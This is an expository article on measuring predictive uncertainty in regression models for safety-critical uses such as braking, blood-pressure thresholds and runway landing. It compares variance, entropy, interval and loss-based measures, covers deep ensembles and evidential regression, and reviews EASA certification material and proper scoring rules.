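# Single-number and richer measures of uncertainty for regression in safety-critical machine learning

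## What a regression model can say about its own uncertainty

Regression predicts a continuous quantity, such as a distance, a dose or a temperature, from an input such as a photograph, a patient's record or a row of sensor readings. The model is now often a neural network trained on examples with known answers. People who act on its predictions, in driving or medicine for instance, need some idea of how far off each one may be. Uncertainty quantification, a field between statistics and machine learning, tries to provide this. It usually produces a single number for each prediction, commonly a variance or an entropy. That number depends on what the model outputs and on the formula that condenses the output.

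### From a point to a distribution over distributions

A car might use a camera to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. The simplest regression network returns one value, say 20 metres. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true distance, and the output does not indicate whether the estimate was made on a clear afternoon or on a night of heavy rain. Classifiers produce probabilities by default, but in regression the standard approach is still to predict a single value with no measure of uncertainty, as Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025).

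An error bar adds a margin to a prediction, as in 20 metres, give or take 2. The margin is usually a standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean; its square is the variance. An interval gives the two ends of the range instead. A 90% interval should contain the true distance nine times in ten. A higher level needs a wider interval, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), points out that a 100% interval runs from minus infinity to infinity and is useless.

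A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. Its density is a curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range, and its mode is the value at which the curve is highest. Some densities have more than one peak. If a blurred shape could equally well be a motorcycle at 12 metres or a lorry at 40, a sensible density would have a peak at each distance, and there is probably nothing at the mean of 26 metres. A quantile is the value below which a chosen share of the probability lies. The true distance is below the 5% quantile one time in twenty, and the 5% and 95% quantiles enclose a 90% interval.

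Networks can learn to output such distributions directly. The usual design has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², which together fix a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density. Training minimises

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true value. Nobody has to label the examples with a variance. When the error y − μ is large, a larger σ² shrinks the right-hand term, while the logarithm charges for the increase; for a fixed error the sum is lowest where σ² equals the squared error. Over many similar inputs the predicted variance therefore settles near the typical squared error. Quantile regression does without the Gaussian shape. To learn the 95% quantile, the loss makes each metre of underestimate cost nineteen times as much as a metre of overestimate, which pushes the output upwards until only about one outcome in twenty exceeds it.

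All of this can still be wrong in a way that the output does not reveal. A network trained only on dry roads will also return a mean and a variance for a snow-covered road, and the variance may be far too small. A second-order distribution expresses this kind of doubt by assigning probabilities to the possible predictive distributions. If those are Gaussian, it is a distribution over pairs (μ, σ²). *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) explains that some restriction like this is needed to assign the probabilities, because the space of all distributions over a continuous outcome has infinitely many dimensions.

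### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that more data would not remove. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler. The readings differ a little because the marks never line up with the edge in quite the same way, and taking more readings does not make the next one any less erratic.

The same example can also show epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose the person has taken only two readings and has to predict the third. They don't know exactly where the readings centre or how widely they scatter, since two close values may reflect careful measurement or luck. Two hundred readings would remove most of this uncertainty. Total uncertainty is all the uncertainty about the third reading, including both kinds.

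For the car, aleatoric uncertainty changes with the input. For example, range sensors are noisier for distant objects. Epistemic uncertainty should be high wherever training examples are sparse. A single Gaussian network has a variance output for the noise but no output for the sparseness. The boundary between the two types of uncertainty is partly the modeller's choice. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either type depending on the model class and the inputs, and other critics go much further.

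### Two ways to obtain a second-order distribution

The deep ensemble is the older and more common of the two methods. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell described it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). The method trains several Gaussian networks, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. This provided enough variety, and giving each network its own random resample of the data made performance worse. Each network m returns a pair (μₘ, σ²ₘ), and the equally weighted pairs form the second-order distribution. The pairs tend to be similar near the training data and to differ more far from it.

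The learned variances matter as much as the number of networks. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried the common shortcut of training networks only for point predictions and using their spread as the uncertainty. This gave poorer estimates, and such an ensemble has no term for noise. If disagreement between networks reflects epistemic uncertainty, it should shrink as the training set grows. When Valdenegro-Toro compared several methods on a noisy sine curve with increasing amounts of training data, the ensemble's uncertainty clearly shrank, while that of Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns one network with random units switched off, hardly changed. Gillis and Trappenberg still rank deep ensembles as the gold standard for quality in 2026, although they require training and running every network in full.

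Deep evidential regression needs only a single network and a single pass. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020), the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a second-order distribution over (μ, σ²) called the Normal-Inverse-Gamma. The prediction is γ. The numbers ν and α act like counts of imaginary observations behind the estimates of the mean and the variance, so larger values make the distribution tighter. The expected noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the variance of the unknown mean is β/(ν(α − 1)). With γ = 20, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 10, the expected noise variance is 5 and the variance of the mean is 1.25, as if the mean had been estimated from four measurements.

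Those measurements are hypothetical, so training has to limit how many the model claims when its predictions are poor. The loss rewards fit to the data and adds a penalty equal to the size of the error times (2ν + α), which means that claiming more evidence raises the penalty most where the error is large. Amini and colleagues report that the model is overconfident when the penalty's coefficient is zero, and that too high a coefficient inflates the uncertainty estimates. In their benchmarks, one pass took between a quarter and a third of the time of a five-member ensemble. Fishkov and colleagues note that recent studies question how reliably the method captures epistemic uncertainty.

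### From a distribution to a number

An ensemble or an evidential network represents uncertainty, and a separate formula turns that representation into a scalar measure. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the representation and the measure are largely independent, because any method that yields an ensemble, or samples that can serve as one, works with any measure defined on samples. Two teams with identical networks can report different uncertainties for the same input if they use different measures. Regression work mostly uses two measures, each of which splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

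The variance measure rests on the law of total variance. Write Y for the outcome and θ for the unknown parameters (μ, σ²). Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

where E denotes an average over the second-order distribution. For a Gaussian ensemble the aleatoric term is the average of the predicted variances, and the epistemic term is the variance of the predicted means.

The entropy measure uses differential entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the density, which is higher for flatter, more spread-out densities. Its split is

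H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The aleatoric term, the conditional entropy, is the average entropy of the individual predictive distributions. The epistemic term is the mutual information between outcome and parameters, which is the average drop in entropy from learning which predictive distribution is the right one. A Gaussian with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

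Three ensembles, each of two networks, show how the measures differ. All three predict the distance to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and have the same total variance.

| Pair of networks | Variance: aleatoric | Variance: epistemic | Variance: total | Entropy: aleatoric | Entropy: epistemic | Entropy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast: means 20 and 20, variances 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.22 | 0 | 2.22 |
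| Different spreads: means 20 and 20, variances 1 and 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.97 | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Different means: means 18 and 22, variances 1 and 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 2.05 |

For the pair with different spreads, the entropy split registers a disagreement that the variance split misses. The means coincide and the predicted variances average to 5, so the variance measure gives the same result as it does for two identical networks. The entropies of the two Gaussians are 1.42 and 2.52, which average to 1.97. The entropy of their equal mixture has no closed formula, but is about 2.15 by numerical integration. The mutual information is the gap between the mixture's entropy and that average, which is 0.19 (each figure is rounded separately).

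The network with variance 1 gives a probability of about one in 3.5 million that the vehicle is nearer than 15 metres, while the network with variance 9 gives about one in 21. In terms of the ruler, the readings have the same centre for both networks but scatter more widely for the second.

Bülte and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian predictions, the variance-based epistemic term depends only on the distribution of the means. In one of their examples, the mean is fixed and the variance σ² is uniformly distributed over a range. Widening that range raises the entropy-based term from 0.0004 to 0.0770, while the variance-based term stays at zero.

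With two equally weighted networks, mutual information cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because the only question is which of the two networks is right. The pair with different means is already close to that limit, at 0.63. Moving its means to 10 and 30 metres raises the mutual information only to 0.69, but raises the variance-based epistemic term from 4 to 100. In evidential regression, the two kinds of measure also respond differently to changes of scale. Doubling β doubles the variance-based epistemic term but does not change the entropy-based one, which does not contain β.

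Because the mixture's entropy has to be computed numerically, people often replace the mixture with a single Gaussian, and the result depends on which Gaussian they choose. One option listed by Fishkov and colleagues is a Gaussian with the mixture's own mean and variance, which gives an epistemic term of 0.26 for the pair with different spreads and 0.80 for the pair with different means. In their derivation, Bülte and colleagues use a Gaussian with the averaged mean and the averaged variance, and measure how far each network's forecast diverges from it, which gives 0.26 and 2.0. A reported "entropy-based epistemic uncertainty" for the pair with different means could therefore be 0.63, 0.80 or 2.0, and readers need to know which calculation produced it.

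Unlike the mutual information, the entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has an entropy of 3.72 nats when calculated in centimetres and −0.88 nats when calculated in metres. Differential entropy can be negative, so the aleatoric and total terms can be too.

### How variance and entropy became the defaults

Both measures were first developed for purposes other than safety. The entropy split comes from work on choosing informative experiments. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) traces it from Dennis Lindley's 1956 paper on experimental design through David MacKay's work in 1992 to a 2011 method by Neil Houlsby and colleagues for active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next. In this work, researchers used mutual information to judge which data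 would teach the model most. Yarin Gal and colleagues named the split's terms aleatoric and epistemic in 2017. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to spread this vocabulary, and one of its two test tasks was estimating depth from images.

The variance split entered deep learning at about the same time. Later authors credit both decompositions to Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. That paper was concerned with deciding which data to gather when the noise is complex, and how a control policy should weigh random noise against errors in its model. The variance version came to be used mainly in regression because, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary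 Reduction* (2025) explains, variance needs a numerical target and class labels are not numbers. Convenience probably helped, since a Gaussian ensemble already outputs the means and variances that the formula needs. There is also a deeper link, in that variance follows from squared error and entropy from the logarithmic score, one of the penalties for probabilistic forecasts known as proper scoring rules.

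Both splits are still in common use. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes the entropy split as standard for second-order distributions and the variance versions as standard in regression. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) describes the variance split as exact and easy to interpret, and adds the entropy split to capture disagreement about anything other than means and variances, such as the number of peaks in a density.

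## When one number is enough for a safety decision and when it is not

Variance and entropy measure how spread out a predictive distribution is. A safety decision usually depends on the probability of a particular bad outcome, which can differ greatly between predictions with the same spread.

### Three forecasts with the same variance

Suppose a car is braking for an obstacle and a model predicts its stopping margin, the distance in metres that will remain between the two when the car comes to rest. A margin below zero means that the car needs more road than it has, so there is a collision. The model might return any of three distributions:

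- Forecast A is a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 25.
- Forecast B is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred 4.9 metres either side of 10. The road may be wet or dry, for instance, and the camera image fits both.
- Forecast C gives 96% of the probability to a Gaussian centred on 11 and 4% to one centred on −14, both with variance 1. There may be a small chance of ice.

All three have a mean of 10 and a variance of 25 (25.01 for B, because its offset is rounded up from √24, or 4.899). For C, the mean is 0.96 × 11 − 0.04 × 14 = 10. Its variance is 1 from the width of each peak, plus 0.96 × 1² + 0.04 × 24² = 24 from the peaks' distances from the mean.

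| Forecast | Variance | Collision probability | Entropy (nats) | Central 90% interval | Central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wide peak | 25 | 2.3% | 3.03 | 1.8 to 18.2 | 0.2 to 19.8 |
| B: two equal peaks | 25 | 0.00001% | 2.11 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 3.5 to 16.5 |
| C: a main peak and a rare disaster | 25 | 4% | 1.59 | 8.7 to 12.6 | −13.7 to 12.9 |

The collision probability is one in 25 for C, one in 44 for A and about one in 12 million for B. Anyone who looked only at the variance would treat the three alike.

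Entropy separates the forecasts, but it ranks C, the most dangerous, as the most certain. A system that acted on its lowest-entropy forecasts and passed the rest to the driver would pass on A before C. In both B and C, the two peaks barely overlap, so the entropy of each mixture is the entropy of one peak, 1.42, plus the uncertainty about which peak is right. That uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.69 for B but only 0.17 for C, because C's rarer peak has a probability of just 4%. The location of the rare peak does not affect the entropy, so moving it from −14 to −140 would leave C's entropy at 1.59.

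The 90% interval is no better for C. It is the narrowest of the three and lies on the safe side of zero. A central 90% interval leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, and the icy outcomes have only 4%, so the interval excludes them all. Once the level passes 92%, the lower end jumps to the icy peak.

A mean and a variance do limit the collision probability, but loosely. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of the better-known Chebyshev inequality, gives

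P(Y ≤ 0) ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²) = 25 / 125 = 20%

for a positive mean μ. A margin that is 0 with probability 20% and 12.5 with probability 80% reaches this limit, while one that is 5 or 15 with equal probability never comes near zero. Knowing that the distribution has a single peak lowers the limit to about 9%. Only the further assumption of a Gaussian shape turns the range into one figure, 2.3%.

The collision probability is enough for a decision that depends only on whether a collision will occur, but not for one that depends on how much clearance there will be. If the operator wants at least 6 metres of clearance, the probability of falling short is 41% for B, 21% for A and 4% for C, which is the reverse of the order for collisions.

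### The condition for a summary to suffice

Decision theory gives a general test of whether one number is enough. Let L(a, y) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. The best action for a predictive distribution P minimises the expected loss, which is the average of L(a, Y) when Y follows P. A summary of P is sufficient for the decision if any two distributions with the same summary have the same best action.

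Whether one number is enough for a safety decision depends on both the losses and the range of distributions the model can return. Designers can therefore make one number enough by fixing the losses, restricting the distributions, or combining the two.

Squared error is the standard example of fixing the losses. If the system has to name a value a and pays the squared distance to the truth, its expected loss is

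E[(a − Y)²] = (a − μ)² + σ²

The best a is the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the system can also decline to answer for a fixed penalty, it should decline whenever σ² exceeds that penalty. The variance is therefore the right number for this user, who can treat A, B and C alike.

The losses are different for the car. If every collision is equally bad and every emergency manoeuvre incurs the same loss, only P(Y < 0) matters, so one number is again enough, though it is not the variance. If harder impacts are worse, the probability is no longer enough. Given a collision, the average overrun is 1.9 metres under A and 14 metres under C. Multiplying these by the collision probabilities gives expected overruns of 0.04 and 0.56 metres. C is therefore less than twice as likely as A to end in a collision, but its expected overrun is about thirteen times as large.

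With only two actions, some single number always suffices, namely the difference between their expected losses. Its sign settles the choice. This is probably the best general argument for scalar measures in safety work, where so many decisions come down to going on or stopping. But somebody has to know the losses when the number is computed, and the computation itself may need the whole distribution. (What acting on A, B or C would cost is a matter for the discussion of decision-based tests.)

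### Why the Gaussian case is special

The other option is to restrict the distributions. If every prediction is Gaussian, a mean and a variance are enough for every decision, whatever the loss function. The outcome is then Y = μ + σZ, where Z is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected loss of an action a is E[L(a, μ + σZ)]. Since Z has the same distribution for every prediction, only μ and σ vary between predictions. The same argument holds for any other fixed shape that the model only shifts and stretches, provided that the users know the shape.

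Calculating the collision probability of a Gaussian forecast takes two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The probability is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A forecast with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres has four times the variance of forecast A, but its collision probability is 0.13% instead of 2.3%. Ranking the two forecasts by variance alone would wrongly put A as the safer one. Ranking them by entropy would give the same wrong order, because a Gaussian's entropy increases with its variance.

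Outside the Gaussian case, even the mean and variance together can be insufficient, for example when the distribution is skewed. Suppose a margin never exceeds 15 metres and falls short of 15 by an exponentially distributed amount averaging 5. It has mean 10 and variance 25, and its collision probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. The mirror image of this distribution has the same mean and variance, but it starts at 5 metres and its long tail is on the safe side, so a collision is impossible. Both distributions also have an entropy of 2.61 nats, so the mean, variance and entropy together are not enough to distinguish a 5% collision risk from none.

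Distributions with several modes matter here because deep ensembles produce them. B is the mixture given by two networks with means of 5.1 and 14.9 and variances of 1. A common shortcut replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. This turns B into A and raises the estimated collision probability from almost nothing to 2.3%. It also turns C into A, which lowers the estimate from 4% to 2.3%. The shortcut can therefore cause needless braking or hide a danger, and one cannot tell which from the variance.

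Heavy tails mainly affect the probability of large overruns. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped but has fatter tails than a Gaussian. Scaled to mean 10 and variance 25, it gives a collision probability of 2.0%, slightly below that of A. But the probability of overrunning by 15 metres or more is about one in 620, compared with one in 3.5 million for A. If minor bumps are tolerable and severe crashes are not, the Gaussian understates the relevant risk by a factor of more than 5,000. With two degrees of freedom or fewer, the variance is infinite and can't serve as a summary.

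### A measurement against a limit

Clinicians face the same problem when they compare an estimate with a threshold. Smartwatches and pulse oximeters shine light on the skin and record how much returns with each heartbeat, and models can estimate blood pressure from that signal. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) regard a prediction as incomplete without a quantitative statement of uncertainty. Their *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* addresses both the manufacturers of such devices and the clinicians who rely on them.

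In their example, a clinician will give a drug if some physiological quantity exceeds a limit. The clinician might receive one of four results: a prediction alone, a prediction with an uncertainty bar that crosses the limit, a prediction with a bar wholly above the limit, or a full distribution. The numbers below are for an invented patient, and the limit is 140 mmHg, the systolic pressure at or above which the guide classes a person as hypertensive.

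| What the clinician receives | What follows about the limit of 140 |
|---|---|
| 148 | The pressure is more likely above the limit than below it |
| 148, with a 95% interval from 138.2 to 157.8 | High confidence is not justified; measure again, or with a better instrument |
| 148, with a 95% interval from 141.1 to 154.9 | The pressure exceeds the limit with a probability above 95%; treat |
| A Gaussian with mean 148 and standard deviation 3.5 | The probability that treatment is unnecessary is 1.1% |

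Even the conclusion in the top row requires assuming that the true value is as likely to lie below the prediction as above it. Forecast C violates this assumption, because its mean is 10 but the margin exceeds 10 about 81% of the time. Harris and colleagues point out that the interval that crosses the limit is also useful, because the clinician learns from it that more information may be worth gathering.

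In the Gaussian case, the full distribution adds very little to a clear interval, because a reader who knows the shape can recover the standard deviation from the ends of the interval and work out the 1.1%. The full distribution is more useful when the shape is unknown or irregular. An interval wholly above the limit guarantees that at most 5% of the probability lies below the limit, but it does not show whether those patients would be just under 140 or far under, and the harm from an unneeded drug could depend on that.

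None of this helps if the stated probability is wrong. Harris and colleagues give the example of an error bar labelled 95% that contains the true value only 80% of the time. A clinician would expect the value to fall outside the bar one time in twenty, when the true rate is one in five. They also ask for uncertainty estimates that are reliable when a diagnosis rests on one or a few measurements, which is harder than being right on average over a large test set.

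### Landing on a runway

An aircraft on approach has less opportunity to repeat a measurement. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, examines a system that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway from a single camera. The model predicts a sideways offset of up to 10 metres and a rotation of up to 15 degrees in either direction, and it should reject images outside that range. The controller has to decide in time whether to complete the approach or abort.

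Valentin argues that for that decision a model must give enough probability to every event that may occur, including unlikely ones. The estimate has to include any real chance that the aircraft will enter a state from which it cannot recover. In the braking example, a model that reported only the main peak of C, a Gaussian centred on 11 with variance 1, would be accurate 96% of the time but would put the chance of collision at practically zero. By the same argument, an estimate can be far from the true value and still be useful if the distribution of its errors is known.

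Ordinary calibration requires 90% intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time. Valentin's safety-critical version requires them to contain it at least 90% of the time, so a model may be too cautious but not overconfident. The proposed test uses central intervals and accepts shortfalls of up to 10%, because random fluctuation would otherwise cause sound models to fail. Even with that margin, the test needs roughly 10,000 samples to keep wrongful rejections below 1%.

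The rule is sensible, but this version of the test can miss the events it is meant to protect against. Suppose the true margins follow C and a model reports A every time. A's 90% and 95% intervals each contain the truth 96% of the time. Coverage falls short only at levels above 96%, and by at most four percentage points, which is within the tolerance. The model therefore passes, even though it reports a collision probability of 2.3% instead of 4%. A tolerance of 10% is larger than the collision probability itself. Valentin notes that central intervals are best suited to symmetric distributions with one peak, but changing the type of interval would not fix this problem.

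The distribution of possible answers can also have several peaks for a runway image. For example, a photograph of two adjacent runways has two defensible answers, one for each runway. The thesis excludes such images by assuming one clear peak. Valentin calls this assumption mostly practical, since many methods have difficulty predicting more than one. A system that relies on the assumption needs some other way to recognise images that violate it.

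*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction, which produces sets with guaranteed average coverage, to locating the runway in the image. This step comes before the position estimate, and an error in it carries through to everything computed from it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on the runway and predicts an uncertainty for each. A check borrowed from satellite navigation then looks for points that disagree with the others by more than their uncertainties allow, and rejects faulty outputs during the flight. One number per point may be adequate here because, unlike the single stopping margin in the braking example, each point can be checked against the others. All the points have to fit a single aircraft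 position, so a gross error in one stands out.

### What certifiers require

Certification means that a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Researchers identified uncertainty as a subject these requirements should cover well before regulators had any for machine learning. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and listed uncertainty among six main pillars of certification, alongside robustness and explainability. They found no released standard specific to certifying machine learning. The closest for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as many errors of a trained model do, but it contained no strict criteria for uncertainty.

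Civil aviation has since produced the most detailed public material of this kind. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean published their second report on design assurance for neural networks. The report treats a trained model as a sensor and takes its definitions of measurement uncertainty from an ISO standard. The standard defines uncertainty as either a parameter describing the spread of values that the measured quantity could reasonably have, or a range within which the true value lies. According to the report, engineers usually state an interval with a confidence level such as 95% or 99%.

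When the model is treated as a sensor, its variance is useful because downstream equipment often takes one as input. A Kalman filter, which is usually used to combine successive noisy readings into a running estimate of position, requires errors that average zero, have known variances and covariances, and are uncorrelated over time. If the errors are Gaussian, it is the optimal filter, and EASA and Daedalean note that it remains the best linear filter without that assumption. It meets the sufficiency condition by design because it minimises squared error among linear estimates. Problems arise when someone uses its output to judge a rare event, because the probability of that event depends on the shape of the distribution. Under a Gaussian, about 95% of outcomes lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any shape, needs nearly four and a half to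 guarantee 95%. In the braking example, the Gaussian interval is 0.2 to 19.8 metres, while the Chebyshev interval is −12.4 to 32.4 metres.

The report also warns that errors due to lack of knowledge tend to come in runs. A network that has seen little data from some region of its operating conditions is likely to be wrong on one camera frame after another, which violates the filter's assumption that errors are uncorrelated. A good average over all conditions can hide this, so EASA and Daedalean recommend checking the errors within subsets.

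Certifiers ultimately weigh particular events and their consequences, as the same report shows in a hazard assessment of an advisory system that detects other aircraft. Losing the function is a minor failure if the system warns the crew, a major one if it does not, and a hazardous one if it gives no warning while another aircraft poses a threat. Relating a variance to these categories requires further assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

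EASA's later guidance leaves open how applicants should express uncertainty. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA asks applicants to record safety requirements for the learned component, including performance, reliability and resilience, and requirements for detecting inputs unlike the training data. In a further objective, it asks for metrics, target values and thresholds to confirm in service that the design assumptions still hold. Neither objective prescribes a variance, an interval or a distribution, so an applicant could presumably satisfy both with a single number if it could show that the number captures the failure in question.

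Binding European rules for AI in aviation were still being developed in September 2026. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments on them closed in March, the agency had yet to publish its responses, and a second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also opened Issue 03 of the concept paper for consultation until August, extending the guidance to advanced automation in which the human user may be absent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the older software standards as insufficient for AI-based systems and the new framework as under development. EASA has already been applying its first two concept papers to certification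 projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a project that existing rules do not cover.

EASA (2026) drew up questions for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation regulators, to help authorities that have to judge applications in the meantime. None of the questions is about how a system expresses its uncertainty. However, one concerns whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. A variance of 25 would not adequately answer that question for a model that returned forecast C.

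## The case for a single number derived from a loss

If the losses determine which action is best, they can also define the measure of uncertainty. People who take this view start from the decision, assign a loss to each possible mistake, and compute the uncertainty from those losses, rather than asking whether variance or entropy is the better measure in general.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

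In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues define the uncertainty of a predictive distribution p as

h(p) = minimum over actions a of E[L(a, Y)], where Y follows p

The single number is the loss a decision-maker still expects after choosing the best available action. The idea is much older than deep learning and is credited to Morris DeGroot (1962) and Philip Dawid (1998).

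When the task is to predict a single value under squared-error loss, h equals the variance, because the best prediction is the mean and its expected loss is σ².

Entropy takes one more step. The action is now to report a whole density q, and the loss is −ln q(y), so a forecaster pays more for having given a low density to what happened. The expected loss splits in two:

−∫ p ln q = −∫ p ln p + ∫ p ln(p/q)

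The first term is the entropy of p, which does not depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, ∫ p ln(q/p) is at most ∫ (q − p), which is zero. Reporting q = p is therefore the best action, and its expected loss is the entropy of p.

Other losses give other measures. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, and h is the average distance from it. The three stopping-margin forecasts all have a variance of 25, but their average distances are 3.99 metres for A, 4.90 for B and 1.76 for C. B's is the largest because nearly all its outcomes lie some distance from the median, whereas many of A's are close to it.

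This view is attractive because it leaves little room for personal preference in choosing a measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who has specified a loss has also specified the measure, and that two people with different losses have no reason to use the same one. The number also has a meaning outside the model, because it is in the units of the loss. If handing control to the driver has a known expected loss, the system should hand over whenever h exceeds that loss, and nobody has to tune a threshold on an abstract scale.

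### Proper scoring rules

The logarithmic loss above is a scoring rule, a penalty S(P, y) for forecasting the distribution P when the outcome turns out to be y. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

so that a forecaster who believes Q can do no better than to report Q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

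Brier's score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest at p = q. Replacing the square with the plain difference |p − y| looks harmless, but the expected penalty becomes q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below one half, this falls all the way down to p = 0. A forecaster who believed in a 4% chance of collision would do best to report none, and a model trained on that penalty would learn to deny every rare accident.

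Any decision loss L yields a proper scoring rule, S(P, y) = L(a_P, y), where a_P is the best action under the forecast P. If outcomes follow Q, then a_Q has the lowest expected loss by definition, so no other forecast can have a lower expected score than Q. The rule need not be strictly proper, though. Under squared error, the score depends only on the forecast's mean, so a forecast with the right mean and a badly wrong variance scores as well as the true distribution.

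Every proper rule has an entropy and a divergence. The entropy H(Q) = S(Q, Q) is the penalty for reporting Q when Q is true, and it equals h(Q). The divergence d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(Q) is the extra penalty for reporting P instead.

For continuous outcomes the most popular rule in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most t, the CRPS is the integral over all t of the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most t". An equivalent formula is

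CRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. The score is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that names a single value it reduces to the absolute error. Its entropy is half the average distance between two draws, which for a Gaussian is σ/√π.

### Total, Bayes and excess risk

Fishkov and colleagues turned these ideas into a system of uncertainty measures for regression. The total risk S(P̂, P) is the expected penalty of the model's forecast P̂ when the true distribution is P. The Bayes risk H(P) is the expected penalty that even a perfect forecast would incur, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk d(P̂, P) is the total risk minus the Bayes risk, and it measures epistemic uncertainty.

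The table shows the three risks for a model that reports forecast A, the single wide Gaussian, when the true margins follow C, which includes the rare disaster.

| Score | Penalty when the outcome is y | Total risk | Bayes risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Brier score integrated over thresholds | 2.12 | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic | −ln p(y) | 3.03 | 1.59 | 1.44 |
| Quadratic | ∫ p² − 2p(y) | −0.09 | −0.26 | 0.17 |
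| Squared error | (y − μ)² | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Under squared error the wrong forecast has no excess risk, because A and C have the same mean. Under the other three rules its excess risk is positive. An estimate can also be too cautious for one loss and too optimistic for another. The expected CRPS computed from the model's own forecast is 2.82, the entropy of A. The actual expected CRPS is lower, even though the model understates the probability of a collision.

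P is unknown in practice, so Fishkov and colleagues approximate it with the ensemble. They can treat each network in turn as the truth and average the results, use the mixture of all the networks, or replace the mixture with a single Gaussian. The same three options exist for the forecast P̂. Of the nine combinations, they keep those in which the approximation of P is at least as complex as the forecast.

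The familiar decompositions of uncertainty follow from treating the mixture as the forecast and each network in turn as the truth. The total risk is then the entropy of the mixture, the Bayes risk is the average entropy of the networks, and the excess risk is the difference between the two. With the logarithmic score, the Bayes risk is the conditional entropy and the excess risk is the mutual information. With squared error, the decomposition is the law of total variance. The two default measures therefore differ only in the loss.

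For networks that return Gaussians with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the formulas are:

| Score | Bayes risk: average over networks of | Total risk: entropy of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | σᵢ/√π | Half the average over pairs of G(μᵢ − μⱼ, √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)) |
| Logarithmic | ½ ln(2πeσᵢ²) | No closed formula |
| Quadratic | −1/(2√π σᵢ) | Minus the average over pairs of g(μᵢ − μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²) |
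| Squared error | σᵢ² | Average of σᵢ² plus the variance of the μᵢ |

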